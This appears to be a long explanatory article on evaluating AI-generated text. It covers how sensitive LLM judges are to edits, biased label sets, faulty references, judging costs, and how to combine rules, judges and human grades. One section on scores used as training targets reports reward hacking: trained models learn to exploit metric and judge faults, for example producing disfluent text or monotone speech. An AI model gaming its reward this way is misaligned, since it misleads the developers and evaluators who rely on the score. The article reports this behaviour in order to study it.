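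On average, two annotators agreed on 85.2% of the 478 pairs. After the researchers removed unclear cases, 246 meaningful and 96 harmless edits remained. The harmless ones changed formatting, formality or clause order. The removed cases included edits that made a sentence longer, because the annotators disagreed about whether those edits changed the claim. S therefore does not cover length, one of the best-known influences on judges.

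On average, the seven judges kept their verdicts after almost 95% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed them after only 32% of the edits that should have mattered (R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.093.

Some edits were much harder to detect than others. In the table, scope is how many situations a claim covers, and strength is how firmly it is stated.

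| Edit | What it increases | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | scope | 0.445 |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | strength | 0.379 |
| Present one observation as a general property | scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | scope | 0.299 |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | strength | 0.235 |
| Delete a hedge such as "may" | strength | 0.210 |

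On average, R was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. All seven judges were better at detecting wider claims than stronger ones, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The two groups overlap, since judges detected deleted conditions more often than two of the scope edits. A different grouping of the seven edits fits the results slightly better. The clearest finding is that judges usually miss a deleted hedge, perhaps because the remaining sentence is fluent and shows no sign of the deletion.

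These numbers concern overclaiming in scientific text, and a judge that misses a deleted "may" could still check dates well. Most of the judges were also small, fast models. The paper describes the test as covering four domains but doesn't name them or give separate results for each. If a judge's scale is too coarse, it may detect a change without changing its verdict, which would make R an underestimate.

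### The same test on the bridge answers

Chen and colleagues did not test ROUGE or word error rate, but we can run a very small version of their test on the answers about the Golden Gate Bridge. An exact copy of the reference has a ROUGE-L of 1. Shortening it to candidate A or expanding it to candidate C cuts the score to about a third, even though the answer is still right. Changing the year makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 0.80.

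With a cut-off of 0.3, all of these answers pass, so S is 1 and R is 0. With a cut-off of 0.9, only the exact copy passes, so S is 0 and R is 1. The two useless judges get the same values. No cut-off can reject the wrong year and still accept either of the right answers, and the same is true of word error rate.

Three edits to one sentence are too few to estimate ROUGE's S and R in general. An evaluator can estimate them roughly for a particular task by taking a few dozen correct answers from it, writing one harmless and one meaningful edit of each, and counting how often each kind of edit changes the verdict. The same test works for formulas and language-model judges.

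### Labels that surface features can predict

Evaluators more often test a score by comparing it with existing labels, and Chen and colleagues argue that these labels partly explain why nobody had reported such low sensitivity. They trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and short character sequences, and applied them to five public label sets. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers with the better one labelled, so guessing would be right half the time. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single answers.

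| Label set | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | how each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | how each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | how each pair was built | 54.7% |

A judge that agreed with 65% of the MT-Bench votes would therefore have done worse than a program that uses only surface features and can't distinguish true sentences from false ones. Strong judges do better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, well above what surface features explain.

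Removing one surface clue can create another. RewardBench was designed to keep the better answer from being the longer one, but as a result a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, where surface clues reveal the better answer least, includes every pair in three styles.

Features other than quality can also predict the labels. *Style over Substance* (2026) studied people's preferences between machine-written descriptions of emotions. A predictor that knew only which system had written each description scored 65.5, while a judge model trained for the task scored 66.5. Some systems may write better descriptions, but agreement with these labels doesn't show that a judge has assessed the individual descriptions. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Always picking the longer answer would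 have matched the intended ranking far more often than the human annotators, who matched it 66.9% of the time.

In some datasets, surface features such as length barely predict which answers people prefer. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), simple rules based on such features predicted only 51.8% to 52.9% of human preferences. Because this figure varies so much between datasets, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how often the best surface predictor agrees with human preferences alongside the judge's own agreement rate.

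### Wrong and incomplete references

Mistakes in a reference answer affect any score that relies on it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists identify the causes of 308 apparent errors on six sets of physics questions. Only 19 were the model's errors. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The table covers the four sets where the physicists checked questions on which graders had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol.

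| Question set | Grader | Faulty question or reference | Right answer rejected | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | LLM judge | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| UGPhysics | rules and an LLM judge | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | rules | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | rules | 26 | 48 | 0 |

In the audit, 88 of the 130 answers rejected by rules alone were correct, compared with 7 of the 120 rejected where a judge was involved. PHYBench's rule-based formula, for example, uses the edit distance between mathematical expressions. It gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference was √6*P*/18, although the two are equal. The audit covered only rejected answers, so it didn't measure how often the judges accepted wrong ones.

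Better grading can't make up for a bad reference answer. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, experts corrected 29 questions or reference answers and removed one. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

Reference answers generated by a program can all share one mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the program behind a tax benchmark omitted a rule that stops one line of the form from going below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

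A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) points out that annotators who search a document collection may miss relevant passages, especially for broad questions such as how to open a small business. A system that finds more than the annotators did may lose points for it.

On some tasks, a reference does not help a judge detect errors and can make it less precise. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how well judges detect errors when given different materials. On news summaries, a judge with only a reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it had with neither reference nor article (0.5 is chance). With the article, the three judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article.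 On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. References probably work less well for summaries because a good summary can leave out things that the reference includes, and a judge that compares the two may treat the difference as an error. A reference also helped a great deal in the *RAVEL* test of writing tasks, but there the judge was rating overall quality instead of looking for errors.

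Faulty references may matter more with newer judges. In the swapped-reference test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 followed wrong references almost as closely as correct ones on all four question sets, so it would usually reject a right answer if the reference were wrong.

One way to find faulty references is to look for questions that every model gets "wrong". In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models missed 107 medical questions. In the three examples in the paper, the models agreed with each other but not with the answer key, and one of the questions referred to a figure that the dataset didn't contain. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabeled items in a similar way. Models can also make the same mistake, so a person still has to check each case.

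### Can a judge stand in for a person?

Chehbouni and colleagues question four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges: that these judges can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cost-effective. The first three directly concern validity.

Their objection to the first assumption begins with the human ratings. SummEval's annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later studies used those ratings to validate judges that had different instructions. In one study, the judge scored fluency from 1 to 3 using a different definition. In another, it chose the more fluent of two summaries without being given a definition. When such a judge's judgments correlate with the SummEval ratings, it is unclear which quality both measure.

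Language-model judges sometimes score by a different definition of a criterion than the one in the prompt, or mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Their explanations can sound convincing without showing what produced the score. When developers use related models to write training data, train a system and score the result, a high score may partly reflect the system's resemblance to its judge.

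*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) seems to support these doubts. Three language-model judges rated how comprehensive legal analyses were. Their agreement with each other was 0.41, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.09 among three human annotators. The judges' correlations with the average human rating were between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share a rating pattern of their own.

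But the human ratings were too noisy to be a fair test. If single raters agree at 0.09, a standard formula puts the reliability of a three-person average at (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. The judges' correlations were below 0.48, but much closer to it than to 1.

The best defense of language-model judges is that human annotators also make mistakes, so an evaluator should compare judges with the people they would replace. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this comparison into a pass-or-fail test. The evaluator leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators by a statistical test, which can include a small bonus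 for the judge.

Language-model judges have passed this test on more than one task. In *LEXam* (2025), a panel of models judging 50 law exam answers won against all three legal experts without a bonus. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge that compared each answer with a correct one won against two of three graduate students with a bonus of 0.1.

Passing the test is good evidence that a judge can replace those annotators on similar answers. It doesn't show that the annotators measured the right quality. If they all favored long answers, a judge with the same preference would also pass. The test therefore works best when researchers also check how the judge scores answers edited in ways that have a known effect on quality. Chehbouni and colleagues still see a use for carefully tested judges, for example to spare people from reading harmful text.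 Their doubts about human ratings also apply to ROUGE, since researchers validate it against the same ratings.

### When the score becomes a training target

Faults in a score matter more when developers train a model to raise that score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, receives a score for each as a reward, and becomes more likely to write answers like the best-scoring ones. It can learn anything that raises the score, including ways to exploit those faults.

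*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes how early systems trained to raise word-overlap scores learned to produce the right words in text that wasn't fluent. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem. Error rates have a similar weakness. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) trained speech synthesizers to lower the character error rate of transcripts of their speech. The resulting models had the lowest error rates in the study, but their voices became monotone and listeners found them unnatural. The error rate measured whether the words were clear, and no part of the reward measured intonation. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) therefore combines word error rate with a second model's score for realism.

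Systems can learn to exploit LLM judges as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training is supposed to raise true quality but can raise bias instead.

Word overlap can nevertheless be a good reward. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer that Chatbot Arena users preferred. With five references per question, all written by language models, it did so 74.2% of the time. A large reward model, trained on human preferences to score answers, agreed with users 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6%), and always picking the longer answer matched their choice 65.1% of the time. BLEU therefore did about 9 percentage points better than choosing by length, and the reward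 model about 12.

They then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using either BLEU or a smaller reward model as the reward. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate the reference answers directly. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Model | Before training | Imitating references | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
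| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the three models and was slightly ahead on Llama. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model. One rated the BLEU-trained version at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%, though both had co-written the paper.

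This result is consistent with BLEU's poor record on single answers. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, so BLEU only has to rank them correctly more often than not, and errors partly average out over thousands of prompts. Training also made only one pass through the data, and a longer run might have given the models more opportunity to exploit BLEU's faults.

As with the statistics problems, BLEU did poorly on mathematics. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) also cites several studies in which overlap metrics correlated poorly with human preferences on long answers. BLEU's agreement with users depends heavily on the references. It matched their preferences more than 72% of the time with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% of the time with one from a very small Qwen model,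 less often than always picking the longer answer.

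## What judging costs and why evaluators leave it out

BLEU can score thousands of training answers at almost no cost, but companies that host language models charge for every token a judge reads or writes. The bill for a set of judgments is:

cost = answers × runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

### The price of a judgment

Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, work out this cost for a technical support assistant. Their judge reads the customer's case, the earlier conversation, the documents the assistant retrieved and its answer, then returns eight scores with short reasons. That typically takes about 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At the paper's prices of $3 and $12 per million tokens, the input costs $0.0090 and the output $0.0048, or $0.0138 per judgment. Judging 469 answers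 costs $6.47. (The paper gives $6.60 because it first rounds the price of one judgment to $0.014.)

A larger comparison can cost thousands of dollars. If ten systems each answer 5,000 questions and the judge scores every answer three times, the evaluator pays $2,070 for 150,000 judgments. Comparing the systems in pairs costs more. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so judging each pair once in each order on all 5,000 questions takes 450,000 judgments. At the same price per judgment, that would cost $6,210, and the actual cost would be somewhat higher because each prompt has to include a second answer.

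The cost of judging depends as much on the length of the prompt and reply as on the number of judgments. The prompt for the bridge question has roughly 120 tokens and the reply about 30, so a verdict on candidate B costs about $0.0007, and 150,000 verdicts of that size cost about $108. Reasoning raises the cost, since providers usually bill it as output. If the support judge wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the $2,070 comparison would cost $5,670.

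ROUGE needs only one run because its scores don't vary between runs. ROUGE-L compares every word of the answer with every word of the reference, so if both have 200 words, the 50,000 answers take 2 billion comparisons. By a rough estimate, a laptop can do that in minutes, using less than a cent of electricity.

But ROUGE also needs references, and the support judge doesn't. At two minutes each, writing 5,000 references would take a person about 167 hours. At $20 an hour, that is about $3,300, more than the judge would cost. ROUGE is much cheaper only when the references already exist.

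### Cheaper judges

*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) checks summaries of computer code without reference summaries, for $0.004 each. At that price, checking summaries of all 2,055 functions in the study would cost about $8. The method looks up the other parts of the program that the code uses and splits the summary into sentences. GPT-4.1 mini then checks each sentence for four kinds of error: wrong names, wrong data types, wrong descriptions of what the code does, and irrelevant content. The score is the share of checks that the summary passes. The model can write at most four tokens per reply, which keeps the output cheap.

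The table shows how closely several scores correlated with human labels of factual consistency. Each figure is the average of Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ.

| Scorer | Python code | Java code |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Plain LLM judge | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| G-Eval | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| ReFEree | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement over ROUGE comes from using a judge at all, and the detailed checks add less. The comparison may favor judges somewhat, because language models proposed the labels before three people corrected them. ChatGPT wrote the summaries with deliberate errors, so the results may differ for ordinary summaries.

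Some models cost far less than a few tenths of a cent per verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the faster, lower-priced LLM judges on 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human labels. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The dollar amounts for the LLM judges below are calculated from the paper's cost ratios. The last three columns show how often each scorer matched the human verdict or rating.

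| Scorer | Cost | Time | Chemistry answers | Learner essays | Chatbot dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds | 81.0% | 13.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | 14 minutes | 77.8% | 14.1% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | 105 minutes | 79.2% | 15.0% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20 | 16 minutes | 76.1% | 29.8% | 56.9% |

Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in 4 of 27 comparisons, all on tasks with rating scales, and significantly more accurate in another 4. It did best on yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a required point.

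On the learner essays, Jev and two of the LLM judges matched the human rating about one time in seven, while the Decider matched it 47.1% of the time. Individual human raters matched the average of the other raters 51.4% of the time. Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets with rating scales. Human raters may follow conventions that the written criteria leave out.

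The cheap and expensive models also made many of the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. An evaluator who pays a hundred times more for a second opinion may therefore get the same wrong verdict.

If the price of an equally capable judge fell tenfold in a year, for example, the $2,070 comparison would then cost $207. Evaluators would save less if they switched to the newest model each year or let the judge reason for longer.

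Cost is no longer a good reason to leave a language-model judge out of a test of a few thousand answers. It still matters to companies that want to check every answer their services give. At $0.0138 per judgment, checking a million answers a day would cost $13,800 a day.

### How many papers use a judge

Judges have become common in research, but many papers still do without them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation:

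| Method | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Automatic metrics | about 95% over the whole period |
| Human evaluation | 51% in 2020, 43% in 2025 |
| LLM judge | under 1% before 2023, 46% in 2025 |
| LLM judge checked against people | 16% in 2025 |

The extraction counted a language-model judge in 46% of the 2025 papers, so more than half had none. The true share may be slightly lower than 46%, because in a check of 110 papers the extraction missed no judges but reported some that weren't there. The automatic metrics include BERTScore as well as ROUGE and BLEU.

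The use of language-model judges varies by task. Machine translation papers almost never used them before 2025, and 81.5% reported BLEU. Papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as similar papers without one, so judges don't seem to have simply replaced human evaluators.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of language-model judges in multilingual research, identifies two papers from 2025 that deliberately used objective tests instead of a judge. According to the survey, one cited "self-enhancement bias", a judge's tendency to favor its own output, and the other cited "low reliability in low-resource languages", meaning languages with little data for training models.

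An objective test is better than a judge for anything a program can check, such as whether a reply has exactly three paragraphs, because it is faster and isn't biased toward any model. For other questions, evaluators can reduce self-preference by choosing a judge from a company with no model in the comparison, but the language problem is harder to avoid.

### Delay and confidential data

An affordable judge can still be too slow. At the speeds in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 150,000 verdicts would take about 15 minutes with Jev, 7 hours with Luna and 52 hours with DeepSeek. Sending more requests at once shortens the wait, but only up to the provider's limit.

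A wait of several hours is acceptable for a final comparison, but not when a developer is testing every small change. Waiting is also a problem in reinforcement learning, where the model usually can't learn from its answers until they are scored. Delay is still a good reason to use a formula or a decision model in these cases, though a slower judge can check the final system.

Confidentiality can rule out a judge that runs on another company's computers. In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use language models to label training data. They warn that sending sensitive text to an outside service creates privacy risks, and they recommend running the labeling model on one's own machines. Judges can be run the same way, so confidentiality doesn't rule them out altogether.

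A local judge may give different results, however. Chhabra and colleagues repeated their evaluation of two support assistants, replacing GPT-4 as the judge with Llama 3.3 70B, which companies can run themselves. Both judges gave the assistant based on gpt-oss-120b a higher average score than the one based on Llama. But on short questions, its lead was 0.015 with GPT-4 as the judge, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.65), and 0.058 with Llama as the judge, which was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0005). A company that used only the local judge would have been much more confident in that lead.

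Small local judges can lose much of their advantage over a formula. In the code summary study, a G-Eval judge based on Qwen2 7B had an average correlation of 0.19 with human labels for Java, barely above ROUGE-L's 0.17. Prompt design can recover some of that advantage. With ReFEree's separate checks, the similarly sized Qwen2.5-Coder reached 0.39, close to the 0.41 of G-Eval with GPT-4.1 mini.

### Languages that judges handle badly

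In some languages, a judge may not even return a score. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) tested judges in ten languages and counted replies without a usable score, such as those that the judge cut off early or that the software couldn't read. These are the failure rates for judgments of single answers:

| Judge | English | French | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 30% | 42% | 63% |
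| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 11% | 23% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Llama 3.1 failed to give a usable score for four out of five answers in Bengali, which an evaluator who had tested it only in English would not expect. An average of the usable scores would cover only the remaining fifth of the answers, which may not be typical of the rest. The small Gemma 4 E4B failed on just 1% of the Bengali answers, so size is not the only factor.

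A judge that always returns a score can still be wrong, and researchers check for errors least in the languages where they are most likely. The multilingual survey found 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. For example, one team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers neither compared the judge with human or reference labels nor tested its consistency, and three of those eight used judges on text in low-resource languages.

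The survey also cites a study in which judges' scores for single answers agreed less with people's scores in Bengali and Odia. Another study found that judges' verdicts across 25 languages had an average kappa of only about 0.3 and were least consistent in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem.

Weak language coverage is therefore still a good reason not to use a judge until speakers of the language have checked it. The survey recommends keeping older metrics such as chrF, which compares short character sequences, because they can reveal answers in the wrong variety of a language. These metrics depend on exact wording, so they can't replace the speakers' check.

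### Discontinued judges and older results

The company behind a judge can change or withdraw it, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. In *AU-Harness*, Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit for testing models that understand speech and other sounds. In their main comparison, 10 of each model's 13 scores depend on GPT-4o mini as the judge. According to a footnote, they obtained these results before the API they used to access the judge was discontinued.

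Anyone adding a new model to that comparison now needs a different judge and has to rescore the older models' answers with it. The toolkit's word error rates don't have this problem, because anyone can still calculate them from the transcripts.

Evaluators can avoid most of this by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting form for papers that use judges, covers the judge's version, settings and access date, the API and computing costs, and whether the authors offer an open-source alternative. Saving the candidate answers is just as important, because nobody can rescore lost answers with a new judge.

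Comparison with older papers is probably one of the main reasons researchers still report ROUGE and BLEU. A paper from 2019 may give a ROUGE score but no judge score. Yang and colleagues call the continued use of such metrics "metric inertia". They attribute it partly to older datasets with one reference per question, which makes word overlap a quick and repeatable score.

Different ROUGE packages can give scores about 3 points apart for the same texts, which weakens the case for using ROUGE to compare new systems with older published results. A researcher who has the older system's answers can score both sets with the same ROUGE package and the same judge. If only the published score is available, reporting ROUGE makes sense, but a small difference from the old score means little.

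### The labor of checking a judge

To check a judge, people have to grade some of the same answers. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers with human evaluations of longer generated texts in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. Among the papers that reported these details, the median was 170 samples and three annotators. If all three graded every sample and took two minutes each time, they would need 17 hours between them. The support judge could grade 170 answers for $2.35, so in a small evaluation, checking the judge can easily cost more than running it.

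A sample of 170 answers gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 90%. That is precise enough to rule out a poor judge but not to choose between two good ones. None of the 284 papers includes an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

Most of this work is needed only once. The evaluator can reuse the human grades after changing the judge, so testing a new version on the same 170 answers costs another few dollars. A new language, task or criterion requires new human grades.

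Labor can't fully explain the missing checks, because many researchers collect human grades but don't compare the judge with them. Yang and colleagues found 433 papers that used both a judge and human evaluation, and 179 of them reported no comparison. In 76.3% of those 179, the judge and the people had rated at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison would probably have taken little extra work. Across all 2025 papers, 16% checked the judge against people, about a third of those that used a judge.

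When researchers do report checking judges against people, the two agree more on overall quality than on specific criteria. Yang and colleagues had people read 70 papers, in which the median correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence it was near or below 0.4, with large differences between studies. These figures may understate the judges' ability, because current models nearly always write fluently and correlations tend to be low when most answers are good. But a high correlation for overall quality is not evidence that a judge can measure fluency.

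A small check can also overstate how well a judge agrees with experts. Chhabra and colleagues report that the judge matched the "majority human vote" of two experts on 84% to 91% of 60 answers, depending on the criterion. Two experts have no majority when they disagree, and Chhabra and colleagues don't explain how they handled those cases. Agreement was highest, at 91%, on whether an answer kept commands and error codes intact. The judge's average scores on that criterion were between 0.93 and 0.96, so most answers probably did keep them intact. A judge that approved every answer might have agreed with the experts about as often.

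An evaluator who uses ROUGE instead of a language-model judge to measure correctness still has to compare the scores with human grades on each new kind of task. The evaluator can skip that work only when making a narrower claim, such as that one system's wording is closer to the references.

### Conclusions that a formula can't support

Some conclusions don't require a language-model judge or a human rater. Word error rate can show that a new speech recognizer makes fewer errors, and an exact match can show that a program extracted the right date. ROUGE can show that an update changed a system's answers. But none of these scores can show that a free-text answer is true, that an explanation is coherent or that advice is helpful.

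Bae and colleagues give an example of code that converts the host name in a web address to a standard form and returns the whole address. A generated summary described most of this correctly but stated that the code returns a list of the address's parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, human graders gave the summary 0.60 and ReFEree gave it 0.55. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.18 and its BERTScore was 0.81. In this study, ROUGE-L also gave low scores to accurate summaries and BERTScore gave high scores to inaccurate ones, so a developer can't use either score to decide whether to trust the summary.

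Without a judge or human grades, an evaluator also can't conclude that one system is more accurate than another if they write in different styles, or that a new prompt improved accuracy if it also shortened the answers. ROUGE could favor the less accurate system or prompt, as with candidates B and C.

Many authors don't say which of these conclusions they are drawing. In a sample of 50 papers, Yang and colleagues found that only 21% to 36% of metric mentions came with an explanation of what quality the metric was supposed to measure. Only 6% of the papers included this explanation for every metric they used. A reader who learns that a system gained two points of ROUGE has to guess whether the authors mean that it is more accurate, more complete or just closer to the reference wording.

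A judge that nobody has checked doesn't support claims about correctness either. If confidentiality or the language of the answers rules out a judge, people can grade a random sample instead. Grading 200 answers lets an evaluator estimate a system's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points.

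## Ways to combine cheap metrics with a limited number of judgments

A rule can score the clear cases, and a language-model judge can grade the rest or a sample of it. A few hundred human grades can then be used to correct the judge's total.

### Rules first, then a judge

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that help AI agents recall past conversations, using three question sets. For the multiple-choice set, a program finds the chosen option in each reply and compares it with the answer key. Only replies in which it can't identify an option go to the judge, Qwen3.6-27B. The judge grades all the short written answers in the other two sets, where its verdicts matched human labels on 95.1% and 97.3% of answers. The match was 100% on the multiple-choice set, but that figure comes from comparing option letters and doesn't show how well the judge handles unclear replies.

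Suppose the bridge question had the options (a) 1933, (b) 1937 and (c) 1957. The reply "It opened in 1937" is correct but has no letter, so a rule that requires a letter would reject it. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that rules miss correct answers in this way even on multiple-choice questions.

For free text, a safer design lets the rule accept answers but not reject them. *StudyBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level problem solving, sends a judge every answer the rule doesn't accept. In one run, the rule accepted 739 of 6,720 answers and the judge accepted 1,753 of the other 5,981. The judge raised the score from 11.0% to 37.1%, but it still had to grade 89% of the answers.

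Rules save more work when answers have a standard format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rules accept are right, and that rules accept 86% to 93% of the right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), sending rejected mathematics answers to a judge added about 3 percentage points to the share of right answers accepted. The combination could also do better than the judge alone, because small judges sometimes overthought simple cases.

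The judge can't catch a mistake in an answer it never sees. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that accepts numbers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so "12,001" passes when the right answer is 12,000. A tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect. On the bridge question, a tolerance of 1% would accept every year from 1918 to 1956.

A person can test for such errors by grading 100 random answers that the rule accepted. If all 100 are right, probably fewer than 3% of the answers the rule accepts are wrong. *StudyBench* assumes that its judge would have accepted all 739 answers that the rule accepted.

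A lenient judge can also accept wrong answers that the rule correctly rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Cai and colleagues on mathematics problems, in which a rule accepted no wrong answers but a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of them. If that judge reviewed everything the rule rejected, the combination would also accept about a third of the wrong answers.

### Judging a random sample

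An evaluator who wants to know a system's average score doesn't need a verdict on every answer. Suppose a judge grades 400 randomly chosen answers and passes 280 of them, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 0.70 ± 0.045

The judge would therefore probably pass between 65.5% and 74.5% of all answers. The table shows the margin in percentage points for other samples.

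| Answers judged | 50% pass | 70% pass | 90% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±9.0 | ±5.9 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.5 | ±2.9 |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 | ±2.2 | ±1.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many verdicts. The size of the full collection hardly matters, so 400 verdicts are about as informative for 50,000 answers as for 5 million. They would cost $5.52 at the support judge's price. The sample has to be random, because the first 400 answers in a file may all be about one topic.

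A reliable rule makes the sample more informative. Suppose the rule correctly accepts 60% of the answers, and the judge grades 400 random answers from the remaining 40% and passes half. The estimated pass rate for the whole collection is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%. The graded sample has a margin of error of 4.9 points, but it represents only 40% of the answers, so the overall margin is 0.40 × 4.9, or 2.0 points. A sample of 400 from the whole collection would have a margin of 3.9 points.

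Judging two systems on the same questions can make the comparison more precise. Suppose one system passes on 280 of 400 questions and the other on 264, a difference of 4 points. If each system answered a separate set of questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 6.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If both answered the same questions and got different verdicts on only 64 of them, the margin is 3.9 points.

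### Correcting the judge's total

These intervals account for random variation in which answers were chosen, but not for the judge's mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small set of human grades is imprecise on its own and a large set of judge verdicts is biased, so a correction uses both.

Suppose a judge grades 5,000 answers and passes 70%. People and the judge then both grade another 300 random answers from the same system:

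| Human verdict | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right (200 answers) | 190 | 10 |
| Wrong (100 answers) | 20 | 80 |

The judge accepts 95% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). If a share θ of the 5,000 answers is right, the judge should pass 0.95θ + 0.20(1 − θ) of them. Setting this equal to 0.70 and solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 67%

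Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both sets of answers. In this example, its margin of error is about 4.7 points. The uncorrected interval, 70% ± 1.3, is narrower but doesn't include 67%.

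The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. With these error rates, a system that is right 40% of the time scores 50%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 87.5%. The judge overrates the weak system and underrates the strong one, so a true gap of 50 points becomes 37.5.

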